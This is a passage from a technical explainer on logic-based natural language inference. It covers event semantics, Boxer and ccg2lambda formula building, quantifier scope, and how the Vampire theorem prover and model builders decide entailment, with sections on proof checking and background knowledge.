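The quantifier ∃e is inside the scope of ∀x, so the formula allows a separate seeing event for each boy. If ∃e came before ∀x, the formula would require a single event whose object is identical to every boy, which is impossible if there is more than one boy.

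### Events and adverbs

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that many verb phrases describe events, and that a formula can treat an event as one more individual. In his version, "Barbazoo found an egg" contains find(e, x, y), with the event, the finder and the egg as arguments. Most of the systems here use a later version, which makes the verb a predicate of the event alone and states each participant as a separate fact. Adverbs become separate facts too. "John ran slowly" is:

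∃e(run(e) ∧ subj(e) = john ∧ slowly(e))

The formula for "John ran" is the same but without slowly(e). A statement of the form "A and B" entails A, so a prover can derive "John ran" without any axiom about running or slowness. If the builder instead made a new predicate *run-slowly*, the system would need an axiom to connect it to *run*, and another for every other pair of verb and adverb. The event formula also gives the right entailments under negation, where the direction reverses. "John did not run" entails "John did not run slowly", but the converse fails because he may have run fast.

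When the adverb combines with "ran", the verb's own term has already bound the event with ∃e, so the adverb cannot add a condition on that event. Bos compares two solutions. In the first, which he calls the method of delay, the verb leaves e open and the builder adds ∃e at the front of the finished sentence. This gives the wrong meaning with some subjects. "No boy ran" would become "there is an event that is not a running by a boy", which any other event, such as a sneeze, would make true.

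The second solution is the method of continuation, which both Bos and Haruta and colleagues use. The verb binds its event immediately but keeps a blank, K, for anything that comes later:

ran: λQ.λK.Q(λx.∃e(run(e) ∧ subj(e) = x ∧ K(e)))

In simplified form, the adverb fills that blank with its own condition and leaves a new blank behind it:

slowly: λV.λQ.λK.V(Q)(λe.(slowly(e) ∧ K(e)))

Combining the adverb with the verb and then with "John" gives:

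λK.∃e(run(e) ∧ subj(e) = john ∧ slowly(e) ∧ K(e))

When no more modifiers follow, the builder fills K with a condition that is always true. In Bos's lexicon, the full stop supplies this condition. Its category, `T\S`, turns a sentence into a finished text. Until K is filled, a sentence is a function over properties of events rather than an expression of type t, so the table of types above is a simplification.

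The same mechanism produces false entailments when a word only looks like an ordinary adverb. In one HANS problem, the premise is "Probably the secretary admired the athlete" and the hypothesis is "The secretary admired the athlete". Haruta and colleagues' system treats "probably" as another property of the admiring event, drops it as it would drop "slowly", and answers "yes". The correct answer is "unknown", because "probably" weakens the whole claim, as "allegedly" would, rather than describing how the secretary admired the athlete.

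Haruta and colleagues conclude that the system needs a finer classification of adverbs than CCG categories provide. "Yesterday" and "probably" can both modify a whole sentence, but only "yesterday" is safe to drop, so someone has to record the difference word by word.

### From boxes to first-order formulas

Bos's program Boxer takes CCG derivations, usually from C&C, and builds discourse representation structures (DRSs), informally called boxes. They come from a theory that Hans Kamp developed in the early 1980s to account for pronouns and tense across sentences. A box has two parts: a list of discourse referents, which are the individuals and events under discussion, and a list of conditions on them. Bos, in *Open-Domain Semantic Parsing with Boxer*, illustrates the format with "John did not go to school". Slightly simplified, the box is:

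```
┌──────────────────────────┐
│ x                        │
├──────────────────────────┤
│ named(x, john)           │
│    ┌─────────────────┐   │
│    │ e  y            │   │
│  ¬ ├─────────────────┤   │
│    │ go(e)           │   │
│    │ agent(e, x)     │   │
│    │ school(y)       │   │
│    │ to(e, y)        │   │
│    └─────────────────┘   │
└──────────────────────────┘
```

The standard translation into first-order logic is mechanical. Each referent becomes ∃, the conditions in a box are joined by ∧, and a negated box becomes a negated formula:

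∃x(named(x, john) ∧ ¬∃e∃y(go(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ school(y) ∧ to(e, y)))

The representation of "Every boy ran" contains a condition with two boxes joined by an arrow, one for the boy and one for the running. In the logical formula, ∀ rather than ∃ binds the referents in the box before the arrow.

Boxes let a later sentence refer to something introduced in an earlier one. In the text "Barbazoo found an egg. The spoonbill dropped it", an ordinary formula for the first sentence limits the scope of the egg's variable to that formula, so the second sentence cannot refer to it. With a box, the second sentence can add a referent for "it" and a condition that equates this referent with the egg.

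Finding the right referent for a pronoun is a separate problem. In *Wide-Coverage Semantic Analysis with Boxer*, Bos ran Boxer on seven short texts. One began "Cervical cancer is caused by a virus" and later mentioned a vaccine "that seems to prevent it". Boxer correctly made the vaccine the agent of the preventing, but it resolved none of the text's three pronouns. Bos had no correct formulas to compare with, so he judged the output by eye. He found that Boxer was generally good at identifying who did what to whom and weaker on measurements, some time expressions and most pronouns.

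Boxer's semantic lexicon handles about 600 categories, but a category alone does not always determine the meaning. The category `N/N` covers both the adjective "red" in "red squirrel" and the noun "record" in "record date". "Red" adds a property to the squirrel, while "record" introduces a second thing, a record, and an unspecified relation between it and the date. Boxer therefore also uses the part of speech, and sometimes the word itself. In 2009 Bos reported that the program's coverage of re-parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences, measured as the share that received a well-formed box, was more than 99%, though a well-formed box can still have the wrong meaning.

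### Thinking, knowing and saying

"John thinks that Mary smokes" does not entail "Mary smokes", and Bos uses this pair to explain why the standard translation is inadequate for inference. The natural formula would be think(john, smoke(mary)), but first-order logic does not allow one formula as an argument of another. Adding smoke(mary) with ∧ would also fail, because a prover could then drop the conjunct about thinking and derive "Mary smokes", just as it drops "slowly".

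Boxer's boxes keep the two apart. The object of John's thinking is a referent p, and p labels an inner box that contains the smoking. To preserve this in first-order logic, Bos gives every predicate an extra argument for a possible world, which is a way things might be. Slightly rearranged, and with separate variables for the two events, the translation is:

∃w∃p∃x∃y∃e∃f(john(w, x) ∧ think(w, e) ∧ theme(w, e, p) ∧ agent(w, e, x) ∧ mary(w, y) ∧ smoke(p, f) ∧ agent(p, f, y))

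Here w is the actual world and p is the world as John thinks it is. John does his thinking in w, but Mary's smoking takes place in p. The formula doesn't require p and w to be the same, so there is a countermodel in which Mary smokes only in p.

"John knows that Mary smokes" entails that she smokes. For verbs such as "know" and "regret", Bos adds a hand-written axiom that makes the two worlds identical. He does the same for "say", so "Authorities say Monica Meadows is in stable condition" entails that she is. He admits that this is wrong in general, because people lie, but he finds that it works for most newspaper examples. The axiom for "say" improves results under the loose RTE definition of entailment, but the most common fault that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's experts found in the RTE-3 labels was treating a claim as a fact.

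World arguments can also handle adverbs that weaken a claim. In his 2011 survey, Bos translates "Perhaps the egg belongs to a turtle" as follows:

∃a(world(a) ∧ ∃x(egg(a, x) ∧ ∃w(world(w) ∧ accessible(a, w) ∧ ∃y(turtle(w, y) ∧ belongs-to(w, x, y)))))

In this formula, a is the actual world, and the egg belongs to a turtle only in w, a world that is possible relative to a. Boxer has an optional setting that analyses modal verbs and adverbs in this way. Treating "probably" like "perhaps" would understate its meaning, but it would prevent the false inference about the secretary. Adding worlds makes formulas longer, because every predicate needs an extra argument, even in sentences that don't express belief or possibility.

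### Writing the templates

The other main formula builder, ccg2lambda, leaves the choice of formulas to its users. Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues (2016), in *ccg2lambda*, describe a program that reads a CCG tree and a separate text file of semantic templates. Each template needs at least a category and a lambda term. The template for ordinary nouns has the category N and this term, in which a backslash stands for λ:

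`\E.\x.E(x)`

At a word, the program applies the term to the word's base form. For "woman" the result is:

(λE.λx.E(x))(woman) → λx.woman(x)

One template therefore covers all ordinary nouns. Other templates apply further up the tree, to the meanings of the phrases below. In "Some woman ordered tea", for instance, "tea" has no article, and the parser changes it directly from N to NP. A template for that change supplies the missing quantifier, λE.λF.∃y(E(y) ∧ F(y)), and the sentence comes out as:

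∃x(woman(x) ∧ ∃y(tea(y) ∧ order(x, y)))

A template can set further conditions, such as a particular word, grammar rule or part of speech, or a property of a phrase lower in the tree. If several templates match, the program uses the first one in the file, so a general template can block a more specific one placed after it. Linguists can change the analysis by editing this file rather than the program. The program can also display the tree with the partial formula at every node, which makes it easier to find the template that caused a bad result. The 2016 version came with templates for English and Japanese. It produced only one formula per sentence, and its templates did not cover every category the parsers could assign.

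Haruta and colleagues built their system on ccg2lambda and extended its templates. The extended set has 551 entries for categories and 151 for particular words. The word entries include quantifiers such as "every" and "no", which share a category but differ in meaning, and the comparative words "than" and "as". People have to write and check every entry, but there are far fewer entries than words in the language because most nouns, verbs and adjectives use a general template.

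### Quantifier scope

Some sentences have one parse but two formulas. Bos's example is "A flag was hanging in front of every window". Either one huge flag covers all the windows, or each window has a flag:

∃x(flag(x) ∧ ∀y(window(y) → hang-in-front-of(x, y)))

∀y(window(y) → ∃x(flag(x) ∧ hang-in-front-of(x, y)))

The two formulas differ in scope, meaning which quantifier contains the other. The first entails the second, but not vice versa. A system that wrongly chooses the first formula for a premise may prove invalid inferences, and if it wrongly chooses that formula for a hypothesis, it may fail to prove valid ones.

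The verb's template usually determines which quantifier has wider scope. In the term for "saw" above, Q is outside P, so the subject's quantifier contains the object's. Swapping them gives the object wider scope. Haruta and colleagues put the object outermost in their list of basic templates but the subject outermost in their derivation of "Ann saw a boy". Both orders give the same result for that sentence, since a name has no scope.

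Researchers can store all the readings in one compact, underspecified representation, but Bos rejects this approach for inference because provers need ordinary formulas. His system instead mostly assigns scope by word order. He reports that he has never found a pair in the RTE sets where choosing the correct scope mattered. He bases this on about nine years of working with those sets rather than on a count. His experience suggests that scope is a low priority for news text, but it has less bearing on sets such as FraCaS, which includes many sentences chosen for their quantifiers.

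Negation creates similar ambiguities. "Every boy did not run" can mean that no boy ran or that not all of them did. When a sentence contains "not" or "n't", Haruta and colleagues' system builds two formulas, one with wide scope for the negation and one with narrow scope, and tries the proof with both.

### Composing meanings without a fixed order

Another approach uses the method of composition to generate the readings. *An instructive implementation of semantic parsing and reasoning using Lexical Functional Grammar* (Zymla, Kruschwitz and Zodl, 2025) uses a grammar that describes each sentence both as a tree of phrases and as a structure of grammatical functions such as subject and object. Word meanings are still lambda terms, but the tree does not determine the order in which they combine. Each term instead comes with a formula of linear logic, in which a proof must use every premise exactly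 once.

"Ann saw a boy" illustrates the idea if events are ignored. Let *a* stand for the subject's contribution, *b* for the object's and *s* for the sentence. The sign ⊸ means that the item on its left is used up to produce the item on its right.

| Phrase | Meaning | Linear logic |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | ann | a |
| saw | λy.λx.see(x, y) | b ⊸ (a ⊸ s) |
| a boy | λG.∃x(boy(x) ∧ G(x)) | (b ⊸ s) ⊸ s |

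The program looks for a proof of s:

1. It assumes a temporary object b with the meaning y. "Saw" and "Ann" then give s, with the meaning see(ann, y).
2. It withdraws the assumption, which gives b ⊸ s, with the meaning λy.see(ann, y).
3. "A boy" uses this up and gives s, with the meaning ∃x(boy(x) ∧ see(ann, x)).

Using an implication corresponds to applying a function, and withdrawing an assumption corresponds to adding a λ, so the proof also shows how to build the formula. If both the subject and the object contain quantifiers, either can be applied last, which gives two proofs and two readings. The verb's entry doesn't have to specify which reading is meant.

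Zymla and colleagues discuss a FraCaS problem whose premises are that a Swede won a Nobel prize and that every Swede is a Scandinavian. The hypothesis is that a Scandinavian won a Nobel prize. Their system finds two readings of "Every Swede is a Scandinavian". The sensible one is that each Swede is some Scandinavian or other. The second is that every Swede is the same Scandinavian, which is absurd but supports the same conclusion, so the ambiguity doesn't change the answer here. Zymla and colleagues still take it as a sign that the system needs better control over ambiguity.

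The example also shows a drawback of giving every verb an event. "Is" introduces a "being" event with two participants, and the proof needs an extra axiom to make them the same individual. Boxer can treat "is" either as an ordinary verb or as an equals sign. The equals sign makes some inferences immediate but loses the difference between "John is a teacher" and "John was a teacher".

From this point the system resembles the CCG pipelines. It produces boxes like Boxer's, translates them into first-order logic and calls Vampire. Its hand-written grammar covers part of the FraCaS sections on quantifiers and adjectives. Zymla and colleagues work through five problems but do not report accuracy for the whole test set. On the two problems requiring reasoning about degrees of size or speed, Vampire completed only one of its four checks before the time limit, but that check was enough for the right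 answer. They present the system as a tool for exploring semantic analyses and say it is not yet ready for practical applications.

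## How does a first-order theorem prover decide whether the hypothesis follows?

A theorem prover such as Vampire tests an entailment by adding the negation of the hypothesis to the premises and trying to derive a contradiction. If it derives one, no situation makes the premises true and the hypothesis false, which is the strict definition of entailment. Logicians call this a refutation proof.

To show that "Ann saw a boy" entails "Ann saw a person", the prover starts with the premise, the axiom that every boy is a person, and the negated hypothesis:

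∃x(boy(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = ann ∧ obj(e) = x))

∀x(boy(x) → person(x))

¬∃x(person(x) ∧ ∃e(see(e) ∧ subj(e) = ann ∧ obj(e) = x))

### From formulas to clauses

The prover first rewrites these formulas as clauses, a uniform format that needs only a few inference rules. A clause is a list of literals joined by ∨ ("or"), at least one of which must be true. A literal is a simple statement or the negation of one. A variable in a clause stands for any individual, so ∀ is unnecessary.

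The prover also removes the sign ∃. According to the premise, a boy and an event exist, and the prover gives each a name, here *b* for the boy and *s* for the seeing. These names are called Skolem constants, after the logician Thoralf Skolem, and they must be new. If the prover reused *ann* for the boy, it would add the claim that Ann is the boy. With the names in place, the premise splits into four clauses, one for each of its conditions.

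When ∃ lies inside the scope of ∀, the prover uses a Skolem function instead of a single name. "Ann saw every boy" allows a different seeing event for each boy, so s(x) stands for the event in which Ann saw x.

The axiom "if x is a boy, then x is a person" is equivalent to "x is not a boy, or x is a person". The negated hypothesis means that no x and e meet all four conditions, so for any x and e at least one condition fails. The complete set of clauses is:

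| No. | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | boy(b) | premise |
| 2 | see(s) | premise |
| 3 | subj(s) = ann | premise |
| 4 | obj(s) = b | premise |
| 5 | ¬boy(x) ∨ person(x) | axiom |
| 6 | ¬person(x) ∨ ¬see(e) ∨ subj(e) ≠ ann ∨ obj(e) ≠ x | negated hypothesis |

### The proof, line by line

Vampire has around 200 inference rules, but Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) identify four as the core of its first-order reasoning. In the table, L is a literal; l, r and t are terms (expressions that stand for individuals); and C and D are any other literals in the clauses.

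| Rule | Starting clauses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | L ∨ C and ¬L ∨ D | C ∨ D |
| Factoring | L ∨ L ∨ C | L ∨ C |
| Superposition | l = r ∨ C, and a clause that contains l | the second clause with r in place of l, ∨ C |
| Equality resolution | t ≠ t ∨ C | C |

Resolution derives C ∨ D from the clauses C ∨ L and D ∨ ¬L. This works because L is either true or false. If L is false, something in C must be true, and if L is true, something in D must be true. Superposition uses an equation to replace a term with an equal one. Equality resolution deletes a literal such as t ≠ t, which can't be true because everything is equal to itself.

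The matching parts can differ at first, because the prover uses unification, which finds the most general way to fill in variables that makes two expressions identical. To match person(b) with person(x), for example, it replaces x with *b* throughout the clause.

These rules lead from the six clauses to a contradiction:

| No. | Clause | How the prover gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | person(b) | resolution of 1 and 5, with b for x |
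| 8 | ¬see(e) ∨ subj(e) ≠ ann ∨ obj(e) ≠ b | resolution of 7 and 6, with b for x |
| 9 | subj(s) ≠ ann ∨ obj(s) ≠ b | resolution of 2 and 8, with s for e |
| 10 | ann ≠ ann ∨ obj(s) ≠ b | superposition, using 3 to replace subj(s) in 9 |
| 11 | obj(s) ≠ b | equality resolution on 10 |
| 12 | b ≠ b | superposition, using 4 to replace obj(s) in 11 |
| 13 | □ | equality resolution on 12 |

The sign □ stands for the empty clause. A clause is true if at least one of its alternatives is true, and the empty clause has no alternatives, so it is a contradiction. The premise and the axiom therefore rule out the negated hypothesis.

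Other routes also work. For example, the prover can first apply equality resolution to clause 6, substituting obj(e) for x, which gives ¬person(obj(e)) ∨ ¬see(e) ∨ subj(e) ≠ ann. But every route needs the axiom (clause 5).

### A countermodel for the reverse problem

"Ann saw a person" does not entail "Ann saw a boy". The clauses for this problem are the same except that *boy* and *person* change places in the premise and the negated hypothesis. The axiom is still ¬boy(x) ∨ person(x), so *boy* now occurs only in negated form, in the axiom and in the negated hypothesis. Resolution can remove ¬boy(x) only with a clause that contains *boy* unnegated. Every clause the prover derives from the negated hypothesis therefore still contains ¬boy, and the prover never reaches the empty clause.

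A countermodel gives positive evidence that the entailment fails. It can be very small. Take a situation with a single individual, called 1, and interpret the symbols as follows:

- ann = 1, subj(1) = 1 and obj(1) = 1
- person(1) and see(1) are true
- boy(1) is false

The premise is true because 1 is both a person and a seeing event whose subject is Ann and whose object is 1. There are no boys, so the axiom is vacuously true and the hypothesis is false.

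In this model, Ann, the person she saw and the event of seeing are all the same thing. This is absurd, but the formulas don't rule out an event being a person. Haruta and colleagues use a typed version of first-order logic that keeps events and ordinary individuals apart. Their smallest countermodel would need one individual, Ann, who is not a boy, and one event, in which she sees herself. Either model refutes the entailment.

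### The same problem as input for a prover

Most provers accept problems in the TPTP format. The name comes from a library, Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers, which researchers use to test their programs. The original example looks like this:

```
fof(premise, axiom,
    ? [X] : ( boy(X)
            & ? [E] : ( see(E) & subj(E) = ann & obj(E) = X ) ) ).
```

fof(every_boy_is_a_person, axiom,
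    ! [X] : ( boy(X) => person(X) ) ).

fof(hypothesis, conjecture,
    ? [X] : ( person(X)
            & ? [E] : ( see(E) & subj(E) = ann & obj(E) = X ) ) ).
```

The symbol `?` stands for ∃, `!` for ∀, `&` for ∧ and `=>` for →. Variables begin with a capital letter. The word `conjecture` marks the formula to prove, which Vampire negates automatically. The prover treats both the premise and the background knowledge as axioms.

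The typed format that Haruta and colleagues use begins each formula with `tff` instead of `fof` and also declares what each symbol applies to:

```
tff(event_type, type, event: $tType).
tff(see_type, type, see: event > $o).
tff(subj_type, type, subj: event > $i).
```

Here `$i` is the type of ordinary individuals and `$o` the type of truth values. *See* is thus true or false of an event, and *subj* takes an event and returns an individual. The format also provides integers and arithmetic, which the system uses for heights and quantities.

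Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025), in *The Vampire Diary*, list the labels that Vampire most often prints with its results. Three of them apply to problems with a conjecture:

- **Theorem**: the conjecture follows from the axioms.
- **CounterSatisfiable**: the axioms and the negated conjecture can be true together, so the conjecture does not follow.
- **ContradictoryAxioms**: the axioms contradict each other without any help from the negated conjecture.

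### How Vampire searches

The proof above contains only useful steps. A prover cannot know in advance which steps will be useful, so Vampire works through the possible inferences systematically, a method called saturation. It keeps a set of active clauses, which it has already combined with one another, and a set of passive clauses, which are waiting their turn. At the start, every clause is passive. Vampire then repeats a cycle known as the given-clause loop:

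1. It picks one passive clause, the given clause, and makes it active.
2. It applies the inference rules to the given clause and the other active clauses.
3. It simplifies the new clauses and throws away those it doesn't need.
4. It adds the remaining new clauses to the passive set.

For instance, if boy(b) is already active and Vampire picks ¬boy(x) ∨ person(x), it derives person(b) and adds it to the passive clauses. The loop ends with a proof when the empty clause appears. If the passive clauses run out first, the set is saturated, which shows that no proof exists as long as the set of rules is complete. Vampire also has faster, incomplete settings, but a failed search with one of those doesn't rule out a proof.

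The selection in step 1 has to be fair, meaning that no clause is passed over forever. Otherwise the prover could keep deriving an endless series of consequences and never reach a short proof elsewhere.

Even a fair search can generate too many clauses to handle, so Vampire limits which inferences it makes. One limit is a term ordering, which ranks terms by size or complexity. Because subj(s) ranks above *ann*, Vampire uses clause 3 to replace subj(s) with *ann*, never the reverse. Without the ordering, it could also replace any occurrence of *ann* with subj(s), which would produce longer clauses with no new information.

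Vampire also deletes redundant clauses, which follow from smaller clauses it already has. Once it derives obj(s) ≠ b (clause 11), it no longer needs clause 9, which contains the same alternative and one more. No program can recognise every redundant clause, so Vampire uses quick tests that catch only some of them.

A technique called AVATAR deals with "or". Suppose the premise is "Ann saw a boy or a girl", and a further axiom states that every girl is a person. One of the clauses is then boy(b) ∨ girl(b). Ordinary resolution would carry girl(b) along as an extra alternative through every step about the boy. AVATAR instead splits the clause into parts that share no variables and gives each part a label, say p for boy(b) and q for girl(b). It passes "p or q" to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false labels that satisfies a set of such conditions. The search then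 goes as follows:

1. The solver proposes that p is true. Vampire assumes boy(b) and derives a contradiction that depends on p.
2. Vampire reports that p must be false. The solver proposes q instead.
3. Vampire assumes girl(b) and derives a contradiction that depends on q.
4. The solver now has "p or q", "not p" and "not q". No combination satisfies all three, which completes the refutation.

The result is a proof by cases. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues, 2026) names AVATAR as one reason for Vampire's success.

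### Strategies and competitions

More than 200 options control the search, including the choice of term ordering. Bártek and colleagues call a complete setting of these options a strategy. They describe the prover's behaviour as so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong about which strategy will suit a problem. Users therefore normally run a schedule, a ready-made list of strategies. The developers build schedules with a tool that tries random strategies on training problems and then selects strategies that solve different problems from one another. The schedule `casc` is for finding proofs, and `casc_sat` is for showing that no proof exists.

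Both names come from CASC, the annual world championship for automated provers. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, lists 23 systems for the contest on 27 July 2026 in Lisbon. Vampire 5.0.1 entered all four divisions, which covered first-order theorems, first-order non-theorems, higher-order theorems and problems that consist only of equations. It won all four, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). A year earlier, Vampire had won all eight divisions, the first clean sweep in the competition's history.

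The 2026 contest had no division for typed problems with arithmetic, which Haruta and colleagues' system produces. Natural language inference systems also often use older versions of Vampire. Haruta and colleagues ran Vampire 4.4, and Mikami and colleagues ran 4.9. A newer version may not help them much. The competition favours difficult problems and normally leaves out those that most provers can solve, whereas a sentence or two produces a fairly short list of clauses. Bos found that provers could usually handle the formulas from the RTE sets easily, and he attributes the missed entailments to a lack of background knowledge.

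### Searches that never end

First-order logic is only semi-decidable, so no program can give the right answer to every problem in finite time. If the hypothesis follows, a fair search with complete rules will find a proof, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take. If the hypothesis does not follow, the search may stop, as it does for the reversed example, or run forever.

A single everyday axiom can make the search run forever. "Every person has a parent who is a person" gives the clause ¬person(x) ∨ person(f(x)), where the Skolem function f picks out a parent of x. From person(b), resolution can derive person(f(b)), then person(f(f(b))), and so on without end, because each clause is new.

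Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, found the same asymmetry on a large collection of implications between algebraic laws. Vampire proved every implication that holds and refuted the vast majority, but not all, of those that fail.

A model builder approaches the problem from the other side, by searching for a countermodel. It first fixes the number of individuals. There are then only finitely many ways to interpret the symbols, and a SAT solver can search through them. For the reversed example with one individual, every equation is true, because there is nothing else for a term to stand for. The literals with ≠ are therefore false and drop out, which leaves four conditions:

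- person(1)
- see(1)
- ¬boy(1) ∨ person(1)
- ¬boy(1) ∨ ¬see(1)

The solver makes person(1) and see(1) true and boy(1) false, which is the countermodel described earlier. If one individual is not enough, the model builder tries two, then three, up to a maximum that the user sets.

The ancestor example, which leads to an endless proof search, is easy for a model builder because a single person who is their own parent satisfies both clauses. The model builder fails if further axioms state that parents are ancestors, that ancestors of ancestors are ancestors, and that nobody is their own ancestor. Every person then needs a parent who has not appeared before, so only infinite models remain. Zymla and colleagues point out that their analysis of words such as "faster" also rules out finite model building, because it needs arithmetic, which has an infinite domain.

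Nutcracker, Bos's system, runs a prover and a model builder at the same time. A proof and a countermodel cannot both exist, so as soon as one program succeeds, the system stops the other. The search can end with a proof, a finite countermodel, or neither. Bos used separate model builders such as Mace and Paradox, but the prover Vampire now includes one.

Every practical system also needs a time limit. Haruta and colleagues first run Vampire's `casc` schedule for up to 7 seconds. If the answer is still "unknown", they run `casc_sat` for 1 second. Mikami and colleagues allow 20 seconds to prove the hypothesis and another 20 to prove its negation. The competition allows at least 120 seconds per problem. But Sutcliffe notes that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly, so systems with a short limit probably miss only a few proofs.

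### When the premises contradict each other

A refutation shows that the premises, the axioms and the negated hypothesis cannot all be true, but the contradiction may not depend on the negated hypothesis. If the premises already contradict each other or the axioms, the prover can derive the empty clause whatever the hypothesis is. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, meaning that anything follows from a contradiction.

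Bos illustrates the danger with the premise "A fan is a useful instrument" and the hypothesis "The workers used a fan to prevent overheating". The premise does not entail the hypothesis. But suppose that the system takes "fan" to mean a sports fan. The formula for the premise then introduces an individual *c* that is both a fan of this kind and an instrument, and the knowledge source adds three axioms:

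- Every fan is a person.
- Every instrument is an artefact.
- No person is an artefact.

So *c* is both a person and an artefact, which contradicts the last axiom. The prover finds this contradiction without using the hypothesis, and the system wrongly answers "entailment". It would give the same answer for "The workers did not use a fan".

Nutcracker guards against this by testing for contradictions before it tests for entailment. Bos calls the premise text T and the hypothesis H. For each of the following combinations, together with the background axioms, the system looks for both a contradiction and a model:

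| Step | Formulas tested | Answer if they are contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | unknown |
| 2 | H | unknown |
| 3 | T and H | contradiction |
| 4 | T and not H | entailment |

If all four combinations have models, the answer is "informative", Bos's term for neutral. He uses "unknown" for problems the system cannot judge, whereas test sets such as FraCaS use it for neutral. Step 2 is necessary because a self-contradictory hypothesis follows only from contradictory premises, so testing it for entailment would repeat step 1.

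Bos suggests that a system that finds a contradiction in T could revise its background knowledge, for example by choosing another sense of "fan", though he knew of no system that did so. Some contradictions come from the text itself, as in his invented sentence "David Beckham had a tendon rupture tomorrow". He found none of these in the RTE sets but expects them in less carefully edited text.

Vampire's ContradictoryAxioms label can reveal contradictory premises without a separate test, but not reliably. Vampire stops at the first refutation it finds, which may use the negated hypothesis even when the premises alone are contradictory.

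### Neutral by default

Haruta and colleagues use a shorter procedure that tries to prove the hypothesis and then its negation. If both attempts fail, the system outputs "unknown", meaning neutral. Mikami and colleagues also base the answer on whether Vampire can prove the hypothesis or its negation.

This saves time, but the procedure doesn't test for contradictory premises. Such premises entail both the hypothesis and its negation, and the system answers "yes" because it tries to prove the hypothesis first.

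The greater cost is that "neutral" can have several causes, only one of which is that the sentences really leave the question open:

| Cause | Example | Is there a countermodel? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is really left open | "Ann saw a person" and "Ann saw a boy" | Yes |
| An axiom is missing | "Ann saw a boy" and "Ann saw a person", without the axiom about boys | Yes, with a boy who is not a person |
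| The parse is wrong | "The athletes presented in the library", parsed as a noun phrase | Often, but for the wrong formula |
| Time ran out | A valid inference whose proof takes longer than the limit | No |

A system that fails in any of these ways is still marked correct when the right label is neutral, which makes accuracy scores harder to compare.

Timeouts are the easiest cause to separate from the rest. The earlier version of Haruta and colleagues' system, described in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019), returned an error if it could not build a countermodel of the permitted size. The 2022 version answers "unknown" both when it finds a countermodel and when time runs out. Every problem now receives one of the three labels, but the change discards information that would help with debugging.

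Zymla and colleagues keep that information. Their program checks whether the hypothesis is consistent with the premises and whether it adds anything to them. For each check, it both searches for a proof and tries to build a model. It displays the four results separately, in green for a model, red for a refutation and yellow for a search that gave no clear result. A user can therefore see whether "neutral" rests on a countermodel or only on a lack of proof.

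A countermodel refutes only the entailment between the formulas, so it does not guarantee that the sentences themselves leave the hypothesis undecided. It can still help locate an error. For example, a model with a boy who is not a person shows that the prover lacks the axiom that all boys are people. After a bad parse, however, the model may look sensible, and the mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the formula with the sentence.

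### Checking the proofs

When the prover answers "yes", it also gives a proof that another program can check. This check can rule out a mistake in the prover's reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the formulas match the sentences. In the HANS example where C&C wrongly parsed the lawyer as supporting the athlete, the proof would pass because the conclusion does follow from the incorrect formula.

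Vampire is a large program, and *Case Study* (Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda, 2025) reports that bugs regularly come to light and that others are probably still hidden. The organisers of CASC test for such bugs with problems that have no proof. Any system that reports a proof must be repaired or withdrawn. These tests can expose a faulty prover, but they don't show that any particular proof is correct.

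Petković Komel and colleagues extended Vampire to write its proofs in the language of Dedukti, a proof checker. Dedukti has a small core that checks every step against fixed rules, so users need to trust far less code. On problems from the TPTP library, Vampire solved 7,839 in its normal mode and only five fewer when it also recorded the details that Dedukti needs. Dedukti accepted all the proofs. The median check took 0.006 seconds, but the longest took about 43 minutes.

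In this version, Dedukti could not yet check the SAT solver's final step in AVATAR proofs, and it accepted some of Vampire's rarer inference rules with only a warning. Users also have to check that the proof file reproduces the original formulas correctly.

Bodingbauer and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians. Their version of Vampire turns each step of a proof into a small Lean theorem and then combines these theorems into a proof of the whole conjecture. Lean can also verify the SAT solver's final step. The results depended on the form of the input:

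| Input | Proofs found by Vampire | Verified by Lean | Timed out | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
| Ordinary first-order formulas | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

The lower figure is the relevant one for natural language inference because formula builders such as ccg2lambda produce ordinary formulas, so Lean must also verify their conversion into clauses, including the introduction of Skolem constants. An unverified proof may still be correct. Bodingbauer and colleagues attribute the failures to very large proof files, unsupported or difficult inference rules, time limits and bugs in their own software.

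Both projects had to state explicitly that at least one individual exists, an assumption that is normally implicit in provers. Vampire can therefore infer "Something is blue" from "Everything is blue", but not "Some boy ran" from "Every boy ran", because the individuals may not include any boys.

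## Where do the systems get facts that the sentences leave unsaid?

The systems get most of these facts from dictionaries and databases compiled for other purposes, which cover only a fraction of what the test problems require. Bos measured this shortage by running his system Nutcracker without any added axioms. It found proofs for only 61 of the 3,200 pairs in RTE-2 and RTE-3, and 54 of those proofs were correct (a precision of 88.5%). About half the pairs in such sets are entailments, so Nutcracker missed more than 95% of the entailments.

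### Proofs, models and word overlap on RTE-1

Bos and Markert had met the same problem in 2005, although their system did use background knowledge. For each pair in RTE-1, it drew axioms from three sources:

- **Hand-written rules.** About 20 axioms covered possessives, active and passive sentences, and location. One of them states that if an event is in a place, so is whoever carries it out: ∀e∀x∀y(event(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ in(e, y) → in(x, y)).
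- **WordNet.** If WordNet lists soaring as a way of rising, the system adds ∀x(soar(x) → rise(x)). If it lists two things as different kinds of the same thing, the system adds an axiom that nothing is both.
- **The CIA Factbook.** This supplied geographical facts, such as that Paris is in France.

The WordNet axiom about soaring let Vampire prove that "Crude oil prices soared to record levels" entails "Crude oil prices rise". But Vampire found proofs for only 30 of the 800 test pairs, and 23 of those pairs were real entailments, so precision was 77% and recall 6%. A system that answered "true" for those 30 pairs and "false" for the rest had an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing.

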